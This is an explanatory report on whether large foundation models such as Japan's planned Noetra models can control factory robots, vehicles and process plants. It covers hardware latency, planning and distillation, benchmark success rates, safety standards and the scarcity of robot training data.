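The state $x$ can be a camera image or a compressed description of one. An ordinary video generator can continue a clip of a gripper approaching a stack of pipes, but to compare pulling the top pipe with pulling the bottom one, the model also needs the action $a_t$ as an input. It can forecast further ahead by using each prediction as the next starting point, though small errors add up.

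A robot can use such forecasts to plan. The software proposes, say, 100 movements, runs each through the world model for ten steps, and scores the predicted results, perhaps by how close the pipe ends up to the rack. The robot carries out the start of the highest-scoring movement and then plans again. If the predictions are right, the robot can handle situations that no demonstrator recorded. But each decision in this example takes 1,000 predictions, far too many for a large video model on a moving robot.

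The second use, making training data, is the closest to Noetra's official task. Under an intermediate target in NEDO's basic plan, the multimodal model should be able by March 2029 to generate and supply the synthetic data that companies need to train their own models and more efficient ones. Generated video could show a thousand variations of a part lying in a bin. But video contains no motor commands, so a VLA model can't learn from it directly. Some systems use another model to estimate the movement between frames, and errors in that estimate end up in the training data. NEDO hasn't specified whether the synthetic data should include movements.

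Engineers could also test a controller in a world model instead of a factory. The controller receives a predicted image and computes a movement, the world model predicts the next image, and the loop continues without risk to equipment. The American chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) expects its world models to help Japanese companies test physical AI systems this way before deployment. Hanai listed this use as an open question, and that caution seems right for now. If the world model wrongly predicts that a slipping part stays in the gripper, a bad controller will pass the test.

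Some developers combine prediction and control in one model, called a world action model. In July NVIDIA announced Cosmos 3 Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model that can generate robot actions on a computer inside the robot. According to NVIDIA, developers can adapt it to a particular robot or vehicle in about a day. NEC, SoftBank, Sony, Preferred Networks and Honda's research subsidiary intend to join the group of companies that builds on the Cosmos models. So Noetra's main backers are already working with a rival to the world model that Noetra hopes to have in fiscal 2030. Noetra has not said whether its model will accept robot movements as an input. Without that input, the model would be of little use for planning or for testing controllers.

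### Why a trillion parameters are too slow for a robot

To produce an output, a computer has to read the model's weights from memory and do calculations with them. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, a 2026 paper on a model that steers a rover, gives a formula for the shortest possible time, adding up the blocks of the model:

$$T = \sum_{\text{blocks}} \max\left(\frac{\text{calculations}}{\text{calculations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes read}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

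The second term usually matters most on a robot's own computer. NVIDIA's Jetson T5000, a widely used one, has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read 273 gigabytes a second. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even if engineers compress each weight from the usual 16 bits to 4. A controller that runs at 50 steps a second has 20 milliseconds for each step.

| Model, with 4-bit weights | Memory needed | Data read per pass | Reading time on the Jetson T5000 |
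| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | 500 GB | 1,830 ms |
| 1 trillion, with 30 billion active | 500 GB | 15 GB at best | 55 ms |
| 3 billion parameters | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 5.5 ms |

The trillion-parameter model couldn't run on this computer because its weights would fill the memory of four such computers. Even if it fit, it would miss about 90 control steps during a single pass. The small model fits easily and leaves more than 14 milliseconds per step for everything else. At 16 bits per weight, though, reading its weights would take 22 milliseconds, which is slightly too long for a new decision at every step.

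The middle row describes a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. If 3% of a trillion parameters are active, the computer reads 15 gigabytes instead of 500. Every expert still has to be in memory because the next token may need a different one. The saving shrinks when the model processes an image. Several hundred image tokens pass through together and need different experts, so the computer may have to read most of the model.

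In NVIDIA's own tests on the T5000, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, produced 258 tokens of text a second, compared with 83 for a Qwen3 model that uses all of its 32 billion. The first model was only about three times as fast, despite having about a tenth of the active parameters. Both figures must come from handling several requests at once or a similar technique, since reading the larger model's 16 gigabytes for every token would allow only about 17 tokens a second. A robot waiting for one answer would get it more slowly than these figures suggest.

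All these reading times are lower limits on how long a model takes to run. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) reports that on a Jetson, the steps that turn noise into movement took 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as reading their weights, even with optimised software. The rover's model took 225 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, about twice the theoretical minimum of 108, and the estimated minimum for a Jetson was 340. Methods that need repeated passes multiply the time. Generating 112 movement tokens at 5.5 milliseconds each would take more than 0.6 seconds, which explains the interest in compact codes. Flow matching repeats only the action head, which developers keep small for this reason.

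Producing movements in chunks makes up for much of the delay. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts π0, an American VLA model of about 3 billion parameters, at 19 passes a second on the same type of computer, or 53 milliseconds each. That is too slow to make a new decision every 20 milliseconds, but each pass produces 50 movements, which last one second at 50 steps a second. A pass of 1.8 seconds would require a chunk nearly two seconds long, and by the end of it the robot would be acting on a very old picture.

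A larger computer outside the robot could read the weights faster. One of NVIDIA's B100 data-centre chips can read about 8 terabytes a second, so four chips, each holding a quarter of the trillion weights, could read all the weights in about 16 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues ran their 552-billion-parameter model on four H200 chips and got a chunk of actions every 216 milliseconds, compared with 115 milliseconds for a 2-billion-parameter model on one chip. The larger model had 276 times as many parameters but took less than twice as long, partly because it uses only some of its experts for each token, the researchers ran only the first half of its layers, and the action head added about 70 milliseconds in both cases.

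On a real robot that plugged in a phone charger, the delay grew to 384 milliseconds with the large model and 311 with the small one. The robot still finished sooner with the large model because it spent less time lining up the plug. Successful attempts took a median of 114 seconds with the large model and 147 with the small one. So a large Noetra model could control a robot from a server in the factory, but each robot or small group of robots would need a share of very expensive hardware and a dependable connection to it.

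### A slow planner above a fast controller

Engineers can use a large model for a robot's slow decisions and a small one for the fast ones, because most decisions don't have to be made 50 times a second. If the robot is told to clear a bench and put anything sharp in the red box, the large model analyzes the scene, identifies the scraper as sharp and outputs "pick up the scraper". A small vision-language-action (VLA) model converts that instruction into short sequences of movement several times a second, and the robot's controller follows them at an even higher rate. The large model analyzes the scene again when the scraper is in the box, or after a few seconds without progress.

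Some current systems follow this pattern. Hanai noted that π0.5, a successor to π0, breaks a job into subtasks, and that Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 is an agent that can call outside tools. A general model can also write the movements itself. Researchers have used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way and have also paired it with smaller trained controllers, but Yu and colleagues point out that repeated reasoning makes each decision slow and costly.

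Noetra's first model, the reasoning model, could serve as the planner without producing any movements itself. The fiscal 2028 model would suit the role better because it would accept images. Noetra has not announced such a design, but it would explain how a company with no robot-control department could still be useful for robotics. The link between the models is the weak point. The planner's instruction may require a grip that the small model was never trained to perform, and a one-line instruction leaves out most of the information the planner extracted from the image. An action head that takes the large model's internal numbers as input loses less of that information, but it ties the two models together and needs more hardware.

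Even the small model is usually slower than the robot's controller, so engineers run the two at the same time. In Tencent's system, one program computes the next chunk while another sends out the movements from the previous one. The first movements in a new chunk are out of date by the time it arrives, so the software discards them and joins the rest to the arm's current path with a smooth curve. Without this step, the arm would jerk at every join, which wears the gears and can damage anything fragile in the gripper.

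### Distillation into a small model

The other common answer is to use the large model only during training. Distillation, which Tamba used for language models at SoftBank, works similarly for robots. The large model, or teacher, computes movements for many recorded or simulated scenes, and a smaller student model learns to reproduce them. Training can use either of the losses above, with the teacher's output in place of a person's. The teacher can take two seconds per scene because it isn't controlling a robot in real time. The student has perhaps 3 billion parameters and runs inside the machine without a network connection.

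The student learns only from the scenes its teacher processed. If those scenes didn't include an oily bracket, the student may fail on one even though the teacher would have handled it correctly. Engineers can reduce this problem by running the student in simulation, finding the situations where it goes wrong, and training it on the teacher's outputs for those as well. A small model also has less room for general knowledge, so distillation suits a robot with 20 fixed jobs better than one that must follow any instruction.

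Distillation may be the most realistic route for Noetra, since Preferred Networks has already used it to help shrink a language model. Noetra's planned models could help train a smaller model to recognise parts, judge distances and follow instructions. But they don't produce movements, so the robot maker would still need a VLA model or human demonstrators for that part of the training.

### Vehicles and process plants

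A self-driving car can use the same methods with a different output. The model computes either steering and acceleration or a path for the next few seconds, which conventional software makes the car follow. The time limits are strict because a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 30 metres in the 1.8 seconds that a Jetson would need to read a trillion weights, and 3.6 metres in 216 milliseconds. A car can't rely on a connection to a data centre, so the driving model has to fit on board. The large model could train it or help to test it.

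A blast furnace or an oil refinery is a different problem. It has no arm to guide, and its temperatures and pressures often change over minutes or hours. Ordinary controllers already hold them steady. The commonest type, the PID controller, compares the measured value with a target, called the set-point, and moves a valve according to the error $e$, the difference between the two:

$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(s)\, ds + K_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

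The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants $K$ for each valve. If a furnace should be at 850 degrees and measures 840, the controller supplies more gas. In such a plant, the AI usually chooses the target, or set-point, of 850. It may use hundreds of measurements and send a new set-point every few minutes, and the controller adjusts the valve many times in between. A two-second computing delay doesn't matter here, so even a trillion-parameter model in a distant data centre would be fast enough. If the connection fails, the controllers can hold the last set-points until an operator takes over.

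In January 2024, Preferred Networks and the oil company ENEOS began continuous AI operation of a crude oil distillation unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). The unit has 930 sensors. The AI monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves together, for example to keep the product steady when the refinery switches to a different crude oil. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says the system is now in regular use on this unit and on one that extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The companies have not specified whether the AI sends set-points to existing controllers or positions the valves itself.

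AI can also replace the ordinary controller. The control-equipment maker Yokogawa (2023) reports that ENEOS Materials, a chemical company, adopted an AI to control a distillation column directly after a field test of almost a year. Existing controllers had been unable to control the column, so experienced staff had been setting its valves by hand. Yokogawa's system, which needed only two valves to run the column, learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and favouring those that scored well. The engineers introduced it gradually, and in an early step operators typed the AI's proposed values into the plant's control system themselves (Yokogawa, *"A world's first" is now routine*).

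Neither company describes its plant AI as a foundation model. Each system handles a particular process, which may be enough for controlling a valve. A model like Noetra's could add abilities these systems lack, such as reading maintenance logs, interpreting a camera image of a flame or explaining to an operator why a set-point should change. Noetra has not named a method for controlling plants. The four kinds of data that its fiscal 2028 model will handle do not include sensor readings, so a steelmaker would have to convert the readings into text or train an extra input layer for them.

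## How well such models work today and what a factory requires

Robots controlled by learned models can now sort loose brackets on a car production line with 96% success, but in a recent simulated test no model could put a single piece of laundry into a washing machine. Besides whether a robot can do a task, a factory manager needs to know how often it fails, how long the job takes, who corrects the failures and whether anyone could get hurt.

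### The Mercedes-Benz test

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA model, on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as the company's most capable. The company tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot was Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). It took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and put each one in the right container. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

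The 96% is Google DeepMind's own figure, and the company has not disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long the test ran or how fast the line was moving. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 80% to 99.9%. With 480 successes in 500 attempts, the range would narrow to about 94% to 98%.

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of further training had improved the model considerably and that it lost little performance when the robot moved to the real lines, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). This is encouraging for Noetra, whose plan depends on companies adapting a general model to their own work.

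Results from Google DeepMind's laboratory are much less even. Across more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier model, depending on the type of task. In the examples 智东西 lists, the robot closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from 0%, and picked up pastries with tongs every time, up from 5%. But it swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52% of attempts and folded trousers in 40%.

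A robot using the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up the threads before it turns, and much factory assembly requires the same kind of alignment.

### Tests of general-purpose models

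Independent testers have recently focused on general-purpose language models, which can control a robot by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. It carried over only the notes and code it had written during practice. Across ten tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

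These totals combine tasks with very different results. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, but all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. Simulators only approximate friction and soft materials, so a real robot could do better or worse.

In the robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 test, real two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. People then review the recordings and mark each step, missed grasp and collision. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

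Whether general models have overtaken specialised ones depends on the test. In October, four general models competed with Paimon, a model built for robots, in a simulation called RoboColiseum. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the general models were better at following instructions and judging space, but all four did worse at physical work such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. By late November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index from a firm that evaluates robot models, ranked language models first and second, ahead of every model designed for robot control. OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models in between, which may account for much of the difference.

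Noetra's roadmap does not include a VLA model. The November results show that a sufficiently strong reasoning model can control a robot without one, but the models that did this are the best in the world, and Noetra's first model is unlikely to match them.

They are also slow and expensive. In one set of RoboColiseum tests, the complete system needed an average of 32.5 minutes. Playground projects that within a year the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, in minutes and for about $12 each. At $12 per bracket, a cell that handles one bracket a minute would cost more than $17,000 a day, though a bracket would surely cost less than a hard benchmark task.

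### Robots in Chinese factories

Chinese companies have published some of the best figures from real production, but they measured the results themselves. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports on a trial of PIABOT Robotics' G2 robot at a large electronics manufacturer. According to PIABOT, the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours, or one every 12.6 seconds, without an error. If that shift was typical, the failure rate is very probably below 0.13%, but a company is more likely to publicise its best shift than an average one. Xinhua calls the G2 an "embodied AI" robot, a loose term that can also cover a mostly programmed arm with a learned vision system.

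On another line, a G2 tapped holes in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Aitu, a sewing-technology company, reports that its robots correctly separate pieces of fabric 97% of the time, for one type of product and one type of cloth. It expects a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that humanoids can do single processes well but can't yet run a whole production flow without people.

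Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, uses humanoid robots in its car plant. At a station where they fit self-tapping nuts on both sides of a part, their success rate reached 98%, according to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that this took four months of repeated changes. Their success rate was 90% for sorting console covers and folding bins.

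### What a success rate means on a production line

A robot cell that completes one cycle a minute, day and night, runs 1,440 cycles a day. At a 96% success rate, it fails about 58 times a day. If a product needs ten steps in a row and each succeeds 96% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 66% of the time ($0.96^{10}$).

| Success rate per cycle | Failures per day | Average time between failures | Chance that ten steps in a row all succeed |
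| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 144 | 10 minutes | 35% |
| 96% | 58 | 25 minutes | 66% |
| 98% | 29 | 50 minutes | 82% |
| 99.9% | 1.4 | 17 hours | 99% |
| 99.99% | 0.14 | 7 days | 99.9% |

Raising a robot's success rate from 96% to 99.9% removes 39 of every 40 failures. O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, argues that production managers care little about how many skills a robot has and want it to run thousands of cycles in a row at one station without an unhandled error or a manual reset. A robot would need a success rate of about 99.98% per cycle to have an even chance of completing 3,000 cycles without a failure.

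To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, engineers need about 3,000 consecutive successes, which take 50 hours at one a minute. PIABOT's shift comes fairly close to this. Thirty attempts per task, as in XDOF's test, are enough to compare models but far too few to approve one for a production line.

### Retries and human help

Xiaomi's robots were one percentage point behind its workers, according to Gasgoo, which would put the workers' success rate at about 99%. Car plants run well despite the occasional failure because a worker who sees a crooked nut takes it off and tries again. A robot can do the same if it notices the failure. SiliconANGLE reports that Google DeepMind gave its latest planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, features for redoing failed tasks.

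If every attempt is independent and the robot always notices a failure, the chance that it still hasn't succeeded after $k$ retries is

$$(1-p)^{k+1}$$

If a robot with a 96% success rate retries each failed task once, its failure rate falls to 0.16%, or about two failures a day instead of 58. At 99.9%, one retry would reduce failures to about one every two years. The retries at 96% take nearly an hour of the cell's day, which is acceptable on a line with spare time.

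Neither assumption is quite true in practice. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy for finding the moment when something happens in a video, such as when a cup is full. Catching failures is a different test, but nine in ten seems a fair guess for a good general model. At that rate, the cell with one retry would call for help about twice a day and pass on about six bad trays undetected. Those six cost the most because somebody finds them later, perhaps inside a car. An ordinary sensor, such as a scale under the tray, is often the cheapest remedy.

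Failures also tend to repeat. If half of the 58 failures come from a problem that persists, such as two brackets hooked together, about 30 remain after a retry. Memory helps the robot avoid repeating a failed action. In RoboColiseum, the robot put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept trying the same movement, according to 新智元.

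The remaining failures need a person. If each one takes two minutes to fix, a cell at 96% without retries needs nearly two hours of help a day, and ten such cells would keep one worker busy for 80% of every shift. At 99.9%, one worker could in theory look after hundreds of cells. Between those extremes, a factory can still save labour with an imperfect robot if its failures are easy to see, quick to fix and harmless to the rest of the line. A small buffer of finished trays also helps, because the line can keep moving while somebody untangles the brackets.

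### Keeping people safe

How often a robot drops brackets doesn't show whether it is safe. One that never drops any could still break somebody's arm, so safety engineers deal with injury separately. They assume that the software choosing the movements can produce any movement, including the most dangerous, and put a safety controller between that software and the motors.

This controller is a separate device, or a separate part of the robot's control cabinet, with a short fixed program and usually two processors that check each other. It measures the position and speed of the joints and cuts the power if the arm moves too fast or leaves its permitted space. An outside body can certify it because engineers can analyse every way it might fail. A common requirement for robot safety functions, Performance Level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing by testing that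 a VLA model meets that level would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night would need four months, and engineers would have to repeat the test after retraining the model.

The simplest protection is a fence with a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. People outside the fence are about equally safe whether a stored program or a neural network moves the arm. Most factories already have fenced robot cells, so most learned models will probably enter Japanese plants in these cells.

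Where people need to walk up to the robot, a laser scanner can replace the fence. Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If the system takes half a second to detect someone and stop the arm, that person moves 0.8 metres closer in that time, so the scanner has to react while they are still farther away than 0.8 metres. A learned model makes the calculation harder only if it can choose higher speeds or heavier loads, and the safety controller can limit the speed.

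The third method is to let people and robots touch but limit the force. The accepted limit for a hand trapped against a surface is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object. Arms that meet it have to be slow and fairly light. The limit is meant for blunt contact, so it offers little protection if the robot is holding a sharp-edged sheet-metal bracket. A general model that lets the robot pick up whatever someone asks for makes this problem worse, because the engineer assessing the risk can't list the objects in advance.

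Google DeepMind has tried to make the model itself safer. Software adjusts the robot's movements around hazards as it works, which raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people, according to 智东西. The company also published a test of whether disguised requests can lead a model to take dangerous actions. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of them, but 凤凰网科技 notes that this score doesn't apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5. Such measures should reduce emergency stops, but they can't replace the safety controller, because a rate of 99.5% on a few hundred prompts falls far short of one failure in a million hours.

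A two-legged humanoid falls over if its motors lose power, whereas an arm bolted to the floor is safe once its brakes close. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for machines that have to balance. Until factories have settled rules for humanoids, a wheeled base or a fixed arm is easier to approve.

### The rules in 2025 and 2027

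ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. In 2025, ISO published the standard's first major revision since 2011. Part 1 applies to the robot as its maker sells it, and Part 2 to the finished installation, including the gripper, the parts and the surroundings. The new edition states more precisely how reliable each safety function must be, includes contact limits that were previously in a separate document, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could make the robot unsafe. It also refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because the danger depends on the whole job.

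FANUC or Yaskawa would be responsible for the robot arm, and the company that builds the cell for the installation. This division of duties leaves no obvious place for a supplier of general model weights such as Noetra. The other companies will need information from Noetra that language-model developers seldom provide, such as how the model behaves when a camera fails.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, applies from 20 January 2027 and affects every Japanese company that sells robots or machine tools in Europe. An outside body must assess any system that performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A manufacturer can largely avoid this assessment by leaving the safety functions to a conventional controller and using the model only to choose movements. The whole machine must still keep to its defined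 task and space, even when it works autonomously.

It is less clear how regulators will treat a model whose weights stay fixed after training. The term "self-evolving" fits a model that keeps learning in the factory, one aim of AIST's research, much better than it fits a fixed model. If a model that keeps learning had any part in a safety function, the manufacturer might have to repeat the assessment as the model changed.

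### FRONTia on safety and evaluation

FRONTia's organisers have treated safety mainly as a property of the model. Noetra's July plan includes safety features, but the benchmarks NEDO has mentioned so far don't involve a robot.

None of that would be enough for a factory to decide whether to buy. The useful measures in a robot test are the number of attempts, the cycle time, the share of failures the robot noticed, and the number of times a person stepped in. Noetra could collect these figures without building a robot, because several of its shareholders make robots and many more run factories. AIST's agents group, which already plans to share evaluation methods, could publish a common procedure. A 99.5% success rate over 10,000 cycles on a Japanese line would be more persuasive than anything Google DeepMind has released about Mercedes-Benz.

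### Jobs within reach

Today these models are best suited to jobs with rigid parts, one station and a result that a cheap sensor can check, such as sorting parts into trays or loading and unloading machines. The work also has to vary enough to justify a learned model. If a fixture can hold every part in the same place, a conventional robot is faster and fails far less often.

Fitting parts together is a borderline task for today's models. Xiaomi's 98% success rate at fitting nuts would still mean 29 failures a day in the cell described above. Force sensors may matter less than engineers expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer said that Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, had taught a robot to insert a key using only cameras and more demonstrations.

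In ordinary production, such models cannot yet handle long assembly sequences, varied soft materials or unsupervised work close to people. The large general models, at least, also cannot yet run lines that need a finished movement every second or two. Customers seem to agree. The logistics company GXO has agreed to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

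These limits could ease well before Noetra's omni-modal model is due in March 2029. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the best model now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time would still fail 288 times a day in the cell that runs one cycle a minute.

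## Factory data and the case for a Japanese-built model

A general robot model usually needs recordings of the actual job before it works well in a factory. Such recordings are scarce, and Noetra's backers expect Japanese industry to supply them. Japan probably has useful data, though little of it is ready for training a robot. The backers also argue that companies need a Japanese model to use this data safely. That argument is weaker, because any company can already download a foreign model and train it on its own computers.

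### Why robot data is scarce

Developers of language models took most of their training text from the web. METI's *産業データ・AI政策について*, a set of policy slides from March 2026, warns that this supply will soon run out. The ministry wants Japan to use companies' internal records, which it estimates make up 60% of the data circulating worldwide. Manufacturing accounts for more than a fifth of that, so manufacturers would hold at least 12% of the world's data. But these figures measure volume, not usefulness. A robot developer would much rather have a skilled grinder's notes than a year of warehouse security video, even though the video takes up far more space.

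The biggest gap is in records of force and touch. Suppose a gripper with two fingers has to lift a metal casting. If each finger presses with force $N$, the casting has mass $m$, and $\mu$ measures the friction between finger and metal, the casting stays in the gripper as long as

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a 2-kilogram casting and a dry surface, with $\mu$ at 0.5, each finger has to press with about 20 newtons. A film of oil might lower $\mu$ to 0.1, and then each finger needs 98 newtons. The dry and the oily casting look almost the same on camera. A robot that had learned only from video would drop the oily one, or else squeeze everything hard and bend the thin parts.

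Much skilled work depends on touch in the same way. A worker who pushes in an electrical connector feels a small click when it locks, but may never have thought to describe it. Manuals leave out such details, so a model can't learn them from text.

To record forces, somebody has to put sensors on a gripper or a glove and then do the job. Most robot data also requires a person to steer the robot, so an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time. One maker's robot fingertip produces a camera image of a soft gel and another's produces a grid of pressures, so two companies that want to share data may find that their recordings are incompatible. NEDO describes data from the physical field as "overwhelmingly lacking" in its outline of a project to build a shared data platform for robot models.

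### How much data developers have, and how much it helps

In 2025, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot published AgiBot World, one of the largest open collections of robot data. It contains about a million recordings, totaling nearly 3,000 hours, from around 100 robots. In AgiBot's tests, models trained on it did 30% better on average than models trained on Open X-Embodiment, an older collection from many laboratories.

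Private collections are much larger. Generalist AI, an American company, announced in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects. One person working full time would need about 135 years to record that much. The company said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, it would now have more than 800,000 hours.

Generalist AI also measured how much the data helped. The model's error in predicting the next movement fell along a power law as the amount of data $D$ grew:

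$$E = c\,D^{-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that engineers estimate from experiments. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, to take an illustrative value, halving the error would take ten times as much data. Cutting it to a fortieth, as a robot must to go from 96% success to 99.9%, would take more than 200,000 times as much. This comparison is rough, since errors in predicted movements aren't the same as dropped brackets. Still, it suggests that to reach 99.9%, a factory will need recordings of its own job, together with retries and cheap sensors, because waiting for a bigger general collection won't be enough.

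The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations in 2024 and varied the number of places and objects in them. The more places and objects the training data covered, the better the robots did in new settings, again roughly along a power law. More demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. In one afternoon, four people recorded enough varied data for robots to succeed about 90% of the time at two tasks in unfamiliar settings.

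That result favors Noetra because its shareholders run steelworks, car plants, shipyards and electronics factories. A few hours of data from each would be more useful than thousands of hours from one production line.

### Where the Japanese data would come from

At the launch event on 16 July, the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, argued that Japan's difficulties are a source of data. According to GENIAC (2026), he pointed to the country's elderly population, its frequent disasters and the dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where engineers have to adapt cameras and sensors to intense radiation. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke of the data built up in manufacturing, logistics and infrastructure.

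Much of this data would be of little use for training a robot. A welding robot that repeats a stored path all day leaves a log of joint angles, usually without camera images or instructions, and it varies so little that a million repetitions contain little more information than the first. Records of exceptions would be far more useful, such as a video of a jammed part and the movements a worker made to free it. Factories have had little reason to keep such records, so somebody will have to start making them.

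Written records need preparation too. According to slides on the website of the agriculture ministry, MAFF, company data is "AI-ready" when it has a clear structure, pieces of a suitable size, labels that state what each piece means, and few errors. The slides give the example of technical drawings, which a reader can't understand without knowing the conventions and the parts. Labelling therefore takes up the time of people who know the work, whom a factory can least spare.

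METI pays for some of this through GENIAC. According to GENIAC, 22 companies from its AI-ready data project and the fourth phase of a related project on data systems presented their work to Noetra's and AIST's researchers at the July workshop. METI and NEDO have also offered prizes of up to 50 million yen for AI agents, built on Japanese models and similar technology, that turn manufacturers' unwritten know-how into written knowledge. Such agents would help Noetra's language model more than they would help a robot arm, because they would produce text, such as a veteran's explanation of how to recognize a worn bearing by ear, rather than recordings of the machines.

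The AI Robot Association (AIRoA) collects the recordings closest to what a robot model needs. In 2025 it released 25,469 recordings of a Toyota household robot, about 94 hours in total, which include camera images and the forces at the robot's wrist. This is the right kind of data, but the set is tiny compared with Generalist AI's. METI's Takuya Watanabe told the workshop that FRONTia grew out of the experience of GENIAC and AIRoA.

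AIRoA's next project will put robots into at least 35 homes, according to NEDO. At first people will steer the robots remotely. The association will train a VLA model on the recordings and residents' feedback, let the robots do more by themselves, and then add homes. If each of 35 robots worked two hours a day, they would produce about 25,000 hours of data a year. Generalist AI would add that much in less than three weeks at the rate it reported. The home recordings will also show household items such as laundry and dishes, not factory parts such as castings. AIRoA plans to publish the data in a format compatible with LeRobot, a widely used open toolkit, so American and Chinese developers will presumably be able to train on it too.

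GENIAC's account of the workshop gives no size or date for METI's planned datasets on friction and touch. To be useful for robot control, the datasets would have to pair each reading with the image and movement recorded at the same moment, and cover many materials, both clean and oily. They could be the most valuable data in the programme, because web video can't replace them.

A self-driving project gives an idea of the labour involved. With public funding, the Tokyo company Turing recorded more than 3,500 hours of driving in the city, according to NEDO. The dataset it prepared to link images, language and the car's actions covers just over 100 hours.

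### How rivals could train one model

The simplest method is to pool the data. Every company copies its recordings to a shared store, and Noetra trains on all of them. This should give the best model, because the training software can mix examples from every source. But some of Noetra's engineers are on loan from its shareholders and might see other companies' recordings. A trained model can also reproduce parts of its training data. A machine-tool builder that asked the model for a good cutting speed in titanium might get a setting that a competitor had spent years finding.

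Federated learning avoids the shared store. A coordinator sends the same model to all the companies, each trains it on its own computers with its own data, and only the changed parameters go back. In the standard version, the coordinator then averages them:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Company $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ records, and $w_k$ is the value of a parameter after that company's training. If one company has 300 records and a value of 2.0, and another has 100 records and a value of 4.0, the new value is their weighted average, 2.5. The coordinator sends the average back to every company and repeats the process many times.

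Two of Noetra's shareholders, Kobe Steel and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, have already tried to build a machine learning model with other companies while keeping their data confidential. The National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) led the project and described it in *Building a Machine Learning Model While Preserving Data Confidentiality*, published in February 2025. The other companies were IHI, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Kansai Electric Power and Electric Power Development, and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency also took part. They wanted to predict how long heat-resistant steels last in power plants. Hot metal under load slowly stretches until it breaks, a process called creep. Laboratories measure creep by loading a heated sample and waiting, sometimes for more than ten years, so no company can quickly produce more data, and none wants to give its own away.

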